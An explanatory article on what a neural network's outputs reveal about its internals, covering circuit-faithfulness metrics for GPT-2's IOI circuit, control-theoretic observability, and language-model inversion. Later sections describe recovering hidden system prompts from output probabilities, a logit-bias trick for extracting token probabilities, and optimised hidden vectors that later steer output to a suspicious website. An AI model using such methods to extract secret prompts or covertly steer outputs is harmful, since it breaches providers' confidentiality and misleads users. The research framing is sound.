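# What a Neural Network's Outputs Can and Cannot Show About Its Internal Circuits

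## What does an output-based metric measure about a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers usually explain a particular behaviour by proposing a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "mechanism" for the internal organisation that produces a behaviour and treats a circuit as a description of that mechanism, so a proposed circuit can be wrong.

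The standard test of a proposed circuit is to disable the rest of the network and measure how much the outputs change. An output-based metric is any score computed from outputs alone, whether or not the network was altered internally. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that researchers use these scores both to search for circuits and to choose which candidate to present as the explanation.

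### One prompt through GPT-2 small

The best-known test case is indirect object identification (IOI), where a language model must name the person who receives something. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model.

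GPT-2 is a transformer. It splits the prompt into tokens (here, roughly, words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the model's components have added so far. These components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads, 12 in each layer, move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and copy the name to its own position. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately.

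After the last layer, the readout rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to produce the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p(t) = e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. All the intermediate numbers are called activations, and their values on a given input make up the network's internal state.

Wang and colleagues' explanation uses 26 of the 144 heads and a short algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) pass this information on and make later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Some smaller groups of heads assist, and one group makes the right answer less likely.

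### Ablation and patching

To score these 26 heads alone, a researcher has to ablate the other 118, which means replacing their activations with other values. The simplest choice is zero, but this may not be neutral, because later components may rely on a head's typical output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used each head's average activation over sentences of the same shape with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name occurs twice. Another option, resampling, uses each head's activation on a different prompt.

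More generally, patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The first uses the clean prompt and saves the network's activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its saved clean value. If the output moves back towards "Mary", that activation was enough to restore the behaviour.

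Copying in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, tests whether the activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions can give different results. Suppose component C responds only when A and B are both present. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run then has no effect, while corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. They also note that patching detects only components that process the *difference* between the two prompts. Both IOI prompts call for a name, so patching will not detect the components that determine that a name should come next.

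### Four metrics on one set of numbers

An invented network has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". We first run the intact network on the IOI prompt. We then score two candidate circuits, A and B, each with everything outside it ablated, and finally the network with every component ablated.

| | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Top token | Logit difference | KL divergence from intact network | Normalised faithfulness |
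|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4, 1, 3 | Mary | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit A | 3, 0.5, 2 | Mary | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Circuit B | 4, 1, 5 | the | 3 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Everything ablated | 1.5, 1, 2 | the | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

**Logit difference** is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, so 4 − 1 = 3 for the intact network. Researchers average it over many prompts. In the real GPT-2 small, the average is 3.56. A difference of about 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.5} \approx 33$; *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023). Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when metrics conflict, partly because it filters out components that raise both names equally. For the same reason, the metric can miss a failure: Circuit B has exactly the same logit difference as the intact network but would answer "the".

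**KL divergence** compares the whole output distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p_{\text{intact}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{intact}}(t)}{p_{\text{circuit}}(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The intact network's probabilities are 0.705, 0.035 and 0.259, and circuit B's are 0.265, 0.013 and 0.721. The three terms sum to 0.690 + 0.034 − 0.265, or about 0.46, which is worse than the score for the network with everything ablated. KL divergence detects a difference here that logit difference does not, but it also detects changes that have nothing to do with the task.

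**Answer agreement** is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matches the intact network's. Matching the network's mistakes counts too, since the circuit is supposed to explain what the network does. On this one prompt, A agrees and B does not. Suppose the intact network answers eight of ten prompts correctly, and a circuit matches seven of those eight answers but neither of the two mistakes. The circuit's agreement is 0.7. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores the two groups of prompts separately, which is much more informative. Here the circuit would score 0.875 on the right answers and 0 on the errors.

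**Normalised faithfulness** puts a circuit on a scale between the fully ablated network and the intact one:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{ablated baseline}}{\text{full-model score} - \text{ablated baseline}}$$

With logit difference as the underlying score, circuit A gets (2.5 − 0.5) / (3 − 0.5) = 0.8 and circuit B gets 1. The formula's result can't reflect anything the underlying score doesn't measure.

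Researchers also compute normalised faithfulness in different ways. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the fully ablated network as the baseline. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the run on the corrupted prompt, computes the ratio for each pair of prompts before averaging, and selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. Wang and colleagues' well-known figure of 87% uses no baseline. Their circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, and 3.10 / 3.56 is 0.87. That equals normalised faithfulness only if the ablated network's logit difference is zero.

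Mueller and colleagues add that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the components that help with the task, and finding all components that affect it, including those that hurt. A circuit that leaves out the heads that make "Mary" less likely can score above 1. That is excellent if the goal is performance, but a defect if the goal is to describe what the network does.

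The choice of which answers count matters as much as the formula. If only the two names count, circuit B agrees with the intact network. Published figures for GPT-2 small vary in a similar way. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. Mueller and colleagues report 92% accuracy on IOI when the model generates its answer freely, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts also differ, so the metric does not explain all of the variation, but "GPT-2 small can do IOI" can clearly mean several different things.

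### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, defines measurement validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. Random error makes a score less reliable, but systematic error may not, because it makes the score wrong by the same amount every time. Circuit B's perfect faithfulness score has this second kind of error, and rerunning the test on this prompt will give 1 again.

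The usual metrics also don't measure whether a search would return the same circuit again, because they evaluate only the circuit it has returned. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 resampled versions of a dataset and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They did this for IOI and two other tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and also varied the search settings. Small changes in the data or the settings produced vastly different circuits.

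In the same experiments, KL divergence and the rate of disagreeing answers were highly correlated. But Geng and colleagues find that a KL-based score sometimes gives the better rating to the circuit with worse answer agreement. They explain that a tiny shift in probabilities near a tie flips the answer, while a much larger shift elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

Whether a metric is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Circuit B's score of 1 is a valid measure of whether B preserves the preference for "Mary" over "John", but it does not show whether B reproduces the network's prediction. Judging a paper's score therefore requires identifying the claim it is meant to support.

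### From a score to a claim

For IOI, there are four claims that a researcher might make on the strength of a good score, from weakest to strongest:

1. The outputs match: on these prompts, with this ablation, the circuit's logit difference is close to the full model's.
2. The subset suffices: these 26 heads are enough to do the task.
3. The intact model uses this subset: these are the heads that do the work when nobody is ablating anything.
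4. This is the algorithm: the model finds the names, discards the duplicate and outputs the other.

The score directly supports only the claim about matching outputs. Even the claim that the subset suffices needs qualifying. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they tested their 26 heads, and in a separate test, the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. They also replaced the other heads' activations with averages, which supply grammatical information. Their 87% score supports the claim that the 26 heads recover most of the model's performance on sentences from 15 templates, given working MLPs and average activations in the other heads.

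Getting from there to what the intact model uses is harder. Wang and colleagues give a toy case: a model contains two identical circuits running side by side, and it answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit alone reproduces the outputs perfectly, so each gets full marks for faithfulness, and an explanation that names just one of them leaves out half of what the model is using. Their remedy is a further criterion, completeness. Remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compare the average logit differences $F$ that remain:

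$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything that matters, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$. In the toy case, the gap is not small when $K$ is the whole named circuit, because removing it leaves nothing in the explanation, while the twin still produces the model's output.

A simplified IOI circuit, without the heads that oppose the right answer or those that take over when others fail, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. The 26-head circuit came within 0.46. On faithfulness alone, the simplified circuit would be the better explanation, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. The 26-head circuit passed that test, but when Wang and colleagues searched deliberately for damaging sets, they found that it was incomplete too, with gaps of up to 3.09 out of an original logit difference of 3.56.

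The claim about the algorithm needs different evidence, about what each part does. For the Name Mover Heads, Wang and colleagues used the weights to simulate what a head would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model works by discarding duplicates, mentioning Mary twice should make it give the wrong name a higher probability more often. This happened on 23% of such prompts, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not increase the error rate. This is decent evidence for duplicate detection, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing about the circuit, and that they do not fully understand why the prompts work.

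Barez and colleagues say that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Some researchers now report such results separately, since success on one test does not establish success on another. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tests small transformers on sequences from a known hidden process, separately reports how well the model predicts, whether its activations reveal the hidden state, whether they also reveal how that state moves from one step to the next, and whether changing those activations matters.

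### Recorded and observable activations

When a network's weights are open, a researcher can run it on a prompt and save every activation, which, as Barez and colleagues remark, nobody studying a biological brain can do. An activation saved this way is *recorded*, but that doesn't establish that it is *observable from outputs*, a term from control theory. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) examines observability in Mamba, a language model that carries a hidden state from token to token. It asks whether an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs over a finite interval can determine the internal state at the start of that interval.

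Some activations can be recorded but not observed from outputs. Suppose a component's only effect is to add 1 to every logit. The invented network's logits go from 4, 1, 3 to 5, 2, 4, but the probabilities do not change. Or suppose two heads in the same layer write equal and opposite vectors into the residual stream. A recording shows that both heads are active, but their outputs sum to zero and have no effect downstream, so setting both outputs to zero leaves every logit unchanged.

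Recording the activations does not change the score in either case. Logit difference, KL divergence, answer agreement and normalised faithfulness are all calculated from the outputs alone, so a circuit that includes those two heads gets exactly the same score as one that omits them.

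## When can an internal state be worked out from outputs?

Control theory has an exact answer for linear systems. The simplest such system has an internal state $x$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and two rules:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

The matrix $A$ updates the state $x$ at each step, and the matrix $C$ turns the state into the output an observer sees. The observer knows $A$ and $C$ but not $x$. The system is observable if the outputs over some finite period determine the starting state $x(0)$. The observer can then compute every later state by applying $A$ repeatedly.

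### The rank test

Each output is a linear function of the starting state: $y(0) = Cx(0)$, then $y(1) = CAx(0)$, then $y(2) = CA^2x(0)$, and so on. The observer therefore collects more and more linear equations in the same $n$ unknowns. Stacking the first $n$ outputs gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} y(0)\\ y(1)\\ \vdots\\ y(n-1)\end{bmatrix} = \mathcal{O}\,x(0), \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{n-1}\end{bmatrix}$$

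These equations have exactly one solution if $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$ (the rank test), and infinitely many if the rank is lower. Observing more than $n$ outputs doesn't help, because $A^n$ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of $A$ (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so each later output is a weighted sum of the first $n$.

If the test fails, some nonzero vectors $v$ satisfy $\mathcal{O}v = 0$. Together with zero, they form the unobservable subspace. A system that starts at such a $v$ always outputs zero, which is why course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define an unobservable state as one that an observer cannot distinguish from the zero state. Adding $v$ to any other starting state also leaves every output unchanged, so the observer can determine $x(0)$ only up to the addition of an unknown vector from this subspace. Similarly, when two attention heads write equal and opposite vectors into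 the residual stream, scaling both vectors up by the same factor changes the internal state but not the logits.

### Two numbers and their sum

Suppose the state is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the observer sees only their sum, so $C = [1\;\;1]$. Whether the observer can separate them depends on $A$.

If $A$ is the identity matrix, the state never changes. If the first output is 3, every later output is also 3, whether the state is (1, 2), (3, 0) or (−50, 53). Both rows of $\mathcal{O}$ are $[1\;\;1]$, so the rank is 1, and the unobservable subspace contains every multiple of (1, −1).

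Now let $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$, so that $x_1$ stays constant and $x_2$ halves at each step. Suppose the outputs are 3 and then 2:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 = 2$$

Subtracting gives $0.5\,x_2 = 1$, so $x_2 = 2$ and $x_1 = 1$. The observer still sees only a sum, but can work out both numbers because they change at different rates.

With $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.99)$ the rank is again 2, so the system passes the test. The same starting state now gives outputs of 3 and 2.98, and with perfect measurements the observer correctly computes $x_2 = (3 - 2.98)/0.01 = 2$. But if the first output is measured 0.01 too high and the second 0.01 too low, the observer computes $x_2 = (3.01 - 2.97)/0.01 = 4$ and $x_1 = -0.99$. Errors of a third of a percent in the outputs have doubled $x_2$ and changed the sign of $x_1$. In the previous system, the same errors would shift $x_2$ by only 0.04.

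### The observability Gramian

A yes-or-no test can't distinguish between those last two systems. The observability Gramian can. Over $T$ outputs it is the matrix

$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (A^k)^{\top} C^{\top} C A^k$$

The quantity $x(0)^\top W x(0)$ is the total squared output that a starting state $x(0)$ produces, as Peet explains in *Lecture 17* for the continuous-time version. Starting states in the unobservable subspace produce no output. With $T \ge n$, the system is observable exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of $W$ is above zero. The corresponding eigenvector is the direction in which the starting state has the least effect on the outputs.

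| $A$ | Rank of $\mathcal{O}$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $W$ (two outputs) | Shift in $x_2$ from the two errors of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | 1 | 0 | $x_2$ has no unique value |
| diag(1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.079 | 0.04 |
| diag(1, 0.99) | 2 | 0.000025 | 2 |

The smallest eigenvalue $\sigma_{\min}$ also limits how much measurement error can affect the estimated state. If the errors have total size $\varepsilon$ (the square root of the sum of their squares), the least-squares estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}$. For the third system, this bound is about $0.014 \times 200 = 2.8$, and the errors above come very close to it.

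More outputs can make the estimate much more accurate. After 100 outputs, the third system's smallest eigenvalue is about 2.4, and even if every output is off by 0.01, the estimate is off by less than 0.07. By then $x_2$ has shrunk to about a third of its starting value, so the observer can tell it from the constant $x_1$. But course notes from Stanford show that if the whole state decays over time, noise leaves some uncertainty about where it started even after infinitely many measurements, because later outputs carry less and less information about $x(0)$. The second system has this problem with $x_2$. After ten steps, $x_2$ contributes a thousandth of its original value, so later outputs improve the estimate of $x_1$ but add almost nothing about $x_2$.

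### Kalman: the same outputs in other coordinates

So far the observer has known $A$ and $C$. Kalman (1963) asked in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* how much of a system an experimenter can identify from its inputs and outputs alone.

One obstacle is that the numbers inside a system depend on the coordinates we choose for them. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and describe the state by $z = Tx$ instead of $x$. The rules become $z(t+1) = TAT^{-1}z(t)$ and $y(t) = CT^{-1}z(t)$, and in every output the $T$s cancel:

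$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,Tx(0) = CA^kx(0)$$

In the system with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$, for example, we could keep track of the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $d = x_1 - x_2$. The rules are then

$$s(t+1) = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,d, \qquad d(t+1) = 0.25\,s + 0.75\,d, \qquad y = s$$

The state (1, 2) becomes $s = 3$, $d = -1$, and the outputs are again 3 and 2. The two internal numbers never affect each other in the first description, but each affects the other at every step in the second. A diagram of which part influences which would therefore be different for each description, and no output could provide evidence for one diagram over the other.

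Kalman has a larger example with four internal variables. In the original coordinates, the variables appear heavily interconnected. A change of coordinates separates them into four parts of one variable each, according to whether the inputs can affect the variable and whether it can be worked out from the outputs. A second change of coordinates gives the same four parts with different numerical values and removes some of the connections between them.

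Kalman's main theorem concerns the impulse response, meaning the outputs that follow a sharp pulse at each input when the system starts from rest. This response identifies only the part of the system that the inputs can reach and the outputs reveal, and only up to a change of coordinates. A system with a single internal variable would have the same impulse response as the four-variable example.

A researcher with open weights is better off than Kalman's experimenter, since the weights are no mystery, but an output-based metric makes no use of that advantage. (Neural networks can have equal outputs and different insides too, though their nonlinearities restrict how.)

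A weakness of the Gramian $W$ is that its eigenvalues depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the rank of $\mathcal{O}$. Measuring $x_2$ in different units changes them, even though the system itself stays the same. Comparing the "observability" of two components therefore makes sense only if their activations are on comparable scales.

### Moore: machines whose states look alike

Edward Moore had reached similar conclusions about discrete machines in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have finitely many states. The experimenter chooses the input symbols and sees the output symbols, but can't look inside. Two states are indistinguishable if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both.

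One might expect that if every pair of states is distinguishable, some experiment will reveal which state the machine started in. Moore proved that this is false, in a theorem that *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates and compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A machine with four states is enough to see why:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
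| a | 0 | d | c |
| b | 0 | a | c |
| c | 0 | d | d |
| d | 1 | b | b |

Input 0 distinguishes a from b, since a moves to d and outputs 1 while b moves to a and outputs 0. Input 1 distinguishes a from c in the same way. But input 0 also sends both a and c to d, after which the machine behaves identically whichever of the two it started in. Input 1 does the same to a and b. So if the machine started in a, either first input destroys some of the information the experimenter needs to show that it did.

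Unlike in Moore's machine, the choice of inputs to a linear system doesn't affect which states an observer can tell apart, because an observer who knows the inputs can subtract their effect from the outputs. A researcher can get around Moore's theorem by restarting a model from the same state and trying both inputs, which Moore's experimenter could not do with only one machine and no way to reset it. The states the researcher can tell apart still depend on which inputs they try, and this matters again in the discussion of hidden prompts below.

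Another of Moore's theorems is the counterpart of Kalman's main result. If every state of a machine can lead to every other, then among all the machines that no single experiment can tell apart from it, exactly one has the fewest states, not counting relabelled copies. Outputs can identify this smallest machine, but they cannot show whether the real machine is that one or a larger one with redundant states. Kalman quotes this theorem and remarks that the two results concern "the same abstract facts".

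### Language models as dynamical systems

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models. "Feelings" is the paper's half-serious name for internal trajectories that the output does not reveal. The paper treats the model as a system whose state is its token window, the last $c$ tokens of text. At each step, the network $\phi$ maps the window to a vector $y$, a rule $\pi$ turns $y$ into a token, and the window drops its oldest token and takes in the new one.

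Their first theorem assumes only that $\phi$ and $\pi$ are deterministic. After $t$ steps, an observer can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens of the window, and after $c$ steps, the whole window. The proof is short: each new token in the window is one that the model has just output. (An observer who sees the tokens themselves can do this even if the model picks them at random.)

An observer may be able to work out a model's current window without being able to recover the starting one. For example, if a model with a four-token window answers every prompt with "the the the the", the observer knows the window exactly after four steps but knows nothing about the prompt. Control theorists would call this system reconstructible but not observable. Liu and colleagues add that the model becomes observable if the full prompt counts as part of the output, as it normally does for a user who typed it.

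The theorem is of limited use for interpretability, because the window is text, which a researcher studying a model on chosen prompts already has. The text alone does not give the activations. Liu and colleagues point out that infinitely many vectors $y$ lead to the same token. The invented network from earlier and its circuit A, for example, have different logits but both pick "Mary". A researcher who also has the weights can compute every activation, but only by running the model. In an ablation or patching experiment, even the window and the weights are not enough, because the researcher has set some activations to values that the window would not have produced.

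#### Changing what the model feeds back

The second theorem replaces the choice of a token with linear feedback, $\pi(y) = Ky$, so the window receives a vector of arbitrary numbers. Liu and colleagues state that for some matrix $K$ and some deterministic $\phi$, the system is neither observable nor reconstructible. In the proof, they choose a $\phi$ that keeps the state inside a bounded region containing every possible token window, and they make the output constant throughout that region, so every starting state produces the same outputs.

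The theorem relies on an unstated assumption that the observer cannot see the vector that goes back into the window. If the observer saw $y$ and knew $K$, they could compute each $Ky$ as it entered, and after $c$ steps they would know the whole window, as in the first theorem. The result makes sense for a model that displays words but feeds something else back into its window. It shows that such a system can be built, but gives no reason to think that training would produce one.

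#### Hiding part of the prompt

The more realistic case is a system prompt, which is text that a provider places before the user's and may keep secret. Liu and colleagues tested this case on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B by putting one of 100 possible hidden tokens in front of a user prompt drawn from a collection of film-review sentences. The model then generated up to 100 tokens, always taking the most probable one. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to identical text contained about 35% of the 100 for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden item was a vector, made by averaging ten random tokens, the largest group contained about 70% for GPT-2 and 15% for LLaMA-2-7B.

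Another test used hidden memories, where the hidden slot stores a blend of the highest-scoring tokens from the previous step. The observer knew the slot's initial contents but not which of 20 possible numbers of tokens went into the blend. Up to 80% of these settings were indistinguishable in GPT-2, and 30% in LLaMA-2-7B.

These numbers are for a weak observer, who sees only the chosen words and not their probabilities. A single hidden token also has much less influence than a typical system prompt, and the user prompt wasn't chosen to expose anything. When Liu and colleagues optimised the prompt for GPT-2 to make different hidden tokens produce different outputs, the largest group fell to 1% of the 1,000 hidden tokens in that test. As Moore also found, how much the outputs reveal depends on the inputs the experimenter chooses. The optimised prompt also worked on hidden vectors, but much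 less well on the hidden memories.

Whether an internal state can be worked out from outputs also depends on how long the observer watches. Liu and colleagues used optimisation to find hidden vectors that leave a model's text unchanged for a while and then alter it. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same bland opening sentence with and without such a vector, then continued with examples in one case and a link to a suspicious website in the other. Finding such a vector took under ten minutes on consumer graphics cards. Any claim that a state is observable from outputs, or that two states are indistinguishable, therefore needs to include the period of observation.

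### Gramians in neural networks

The rank test applies only to linear systems, and neural networks are not linear. The usual workaround is to run the network on one input and replace it with its best linear approximation near that point. The network's derivatives are then used as $A$ and $C$.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, does this for small feedforward networks by stacking the activations of all hidden layers into one state vector $h$. The observability Gramian is $C^\top C$, where $C$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to $h$, and its diagonal entries measure how strongly each neuron directly affects the output. One of Moon's examples has two hidden layers of two neurons each and a single output. Only the second layer gets nonzero scores. The first layer also matters, but it scores zero because it affects the output only through the second layer, whose activations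 $C$ treats as separate variables.

Even the second layer cannot be recovered from the output. Its two neurons enter the output with weights 1.1 and −0.7, so raising the first by 0.7 and the second by 1.1 leaves the output unchanged. Both neurons affect the output and get a positive score, but one output cannot determine two activations. The same is true of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $A$ is the identity. A diagonal entry of the Gramian shows whether a component influences the output, but it takes the whole matrix to tell whether an observer can work out the component's value.

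Influence is the more useful quantity for choosing which parts of a network to delete. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) scores the channels of the hidden state in Mamba2, a successor to Mamba. A channel's score is its squared activation (how much the inputs drive it) times its squared output coefficient (how much it affects the output), averaged over sample text. In models with 130 million to 2.7 billion parameters, deleting the lower-scoring half of the channels raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about one point. The 1.3-billion-parameter model started from 13.17.

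So about half of these channels make little difference to predictions on that kind of text. Researchers could not have identified that half from the weights alone, because Menezes and Kyrillidis found some channels with small weights and high activity, and others with large weights that did very little. But their method counts only a channel's effect on the immediate output, on the grounds that later effects decay exponentially. In the two-number system, that shortcut would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal output coefficients for any $A$, even though whether an observer can separate them depends on $A$.

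Linearising can give the wrong answer about whether a system is observable. *Measures of unobservability* (Krener and Ide, 2009) defines a nonlinear system as observable if different starting states always produce different output trajectories. A local Gramian compares a state only with its close neighbours. Suppose the state is a single unchanging number and the output is $y = x^2$. At $x = 1$ the slope is 2, so a small change in $x$ changes the output and the local test passes. But $x = -1$ gives the same output, so the output can't distinguish the two states. The test can also fail when the system is observable. With $y = x^3$, every $x$ has its own output, yet the slope at $x = 0$ is zero, and so is the local Gramian.

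Islam and Bhadani (2026), in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*, make the first of these points about neural ODEs, networks whose state changes continuously instead of layer by layer. These networks may settle into any of several resting points, depending on where they start, and states headed for different resting points can produce identical outputs even when the local Gramian has full rank. Islam and Bhadani trained a network to imitate a resistor, a coil and a capacitor wired in series, and found full-rank Gramians along every trajectory they tried. Their experiment doesn't test this point, though, because that circuit has only one resting point under the constant voltage they applied.

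## How much of a language model's internal state shows in its outputs?

How much of a language model's internal state is visible depends on which outputs the observer sees. A chatbot user usually sees one token per step, while a researcher running an open-weights model can see the logits for the whole vocabulary.

### From one token to the full logits

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a single token carries at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits of information. The final residual-stream vector at each position has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Even at 15.6 bits per token, an observer would need 787 tokens to receive that many bits, and most tokens carry far less because they are partly predictable. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, an observer who sees it output "Mary" learns only that this token had a higher logit than the other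 50,256.

The full logits can be enough to recover the model's final vector exactly. Let $h$ be that vector after normalisation, and let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, so the logits are $z = Wh$. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a 768-dimensional $h$, this gives 50,257 equations in 768 unknowns. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning rank 768, the equations have exactly one solution, and an observer who knows $W$ can compute it as $h = (W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top z$.

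Probabilities are nearly as informative. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so the observer has to work with differences between log-probabilities:

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to recover $h$. The method needs only about as many differences as $h$ has entries, provided the resulting equations are independent. An observer who doesn't know $W$ can still recover $h$ up to an unknown linear transformation.

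Suppose $h$ has two numbers, and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (1, 1) for "the". If $h$ = (4, 1), the logits are 4, 1 and 5. We can recover $h$ from the probabilities alone. The log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "the" is 4 − 5 = −1, the negative of the second number in $h$, and the log-probability of "John" minus that of "the" is 1 − 5 = −4, the negative of the first. If the row for "the" were (1, 0) instead, the probabilities would no longer determine $h$, although the logits still would. For example, $h$ = (4, 1) and $h$ = (5, 2) would give the same probabilities, because moving from one to the other adds 1 to every logit.

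Neither version of the output reveals what normalisation removes. GPT-2's final normalisation subtracts the final vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 6) and (12, 14, 22) both become (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so they produce the same output. In GPT-2 small, the full logits can determine the final vector except for its mean and overall scale.

A language model's outputs need not determine anything in earlier layers, because the final residual-stream vector is a sum, and infinitely many combinations of terms give the same sum. But Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) proved that different prompts almost surely give different residual-stream vectors at the last token, a theorem that *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) builds on. In an ordinary run, the vector therefore identifies the prompt in principle, and rerunning the model on that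 prompt gives all the other activations. This fails if a researcher has ablated or patched something without the observer's knowledge, since different combinations of prompt and intervention can produce the same final vector.

### Recovering hidden prompts

Observers can often, but far from always, recover a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from Llama-2 7B's probabilities, and it recovered 27% of them exactly.

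Their method used only one step's probabilities. Nazir and colleagues reasoned that some parts of a prompt may not affect the output until later, so they collected probabilities over many generated tokens. They compressed each step's probabilities into a short vector using the differences above. They then trained an encoder-decoder model on two million instruction prompts to turn the sequence of vectors back into text. The table shows the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that the encoder-decoder model recovered word for word.

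| Steps in training / in the test | Unseen instructions from the same collection | Code requests | Helpful/harmless chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 / 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 / 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 / 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

A longer observation period raises the success rate a lot, especially for code. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of prompt and on the model. With Llama 3 Instruct, 32 steps gave success rates of 32.6%, 21.6% and 5.1% on the same three test sets, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more robust post-training.

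An observer can recover a model's token probabilities one at a time. Suppose a provider's interface shows only the top token's log-probability but lets users add a bias to any token's logit. A user can raise the bias on a chosen token until it becomes the top token, then use that bias and the displayed log-probability to calculate the token's original log-probability.

These success rates are lower bounds on what the outputs contain, because a better method might recover more. For example, in Bell's experiment with activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a decoder given only the last token's vector recovered no 32-token prompts exactly. A similar decoder trained on the vectors for all 32 tokens recovered 94%. If Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem holds for this model, the last token's vector alone is enough to identify the prompt, so the first decoder failed to extract information that the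 vector contained.

### The region near the readout

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues that most of the residual stream shows only weakly in the outputs. The study covers 18 models from six families, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Guda splits each residual-stream vector into four perpendicular parts:

- P is the component along the unembedding vector of the token that the model is about to pick.
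- D covers the directions in which the rest of the vector varies most across a set of prompts (at most 12 directions in the interventions).
- S covers the next most variable directions (at most 16).
- F is everything left over, which is more than 99% of the dimensions.

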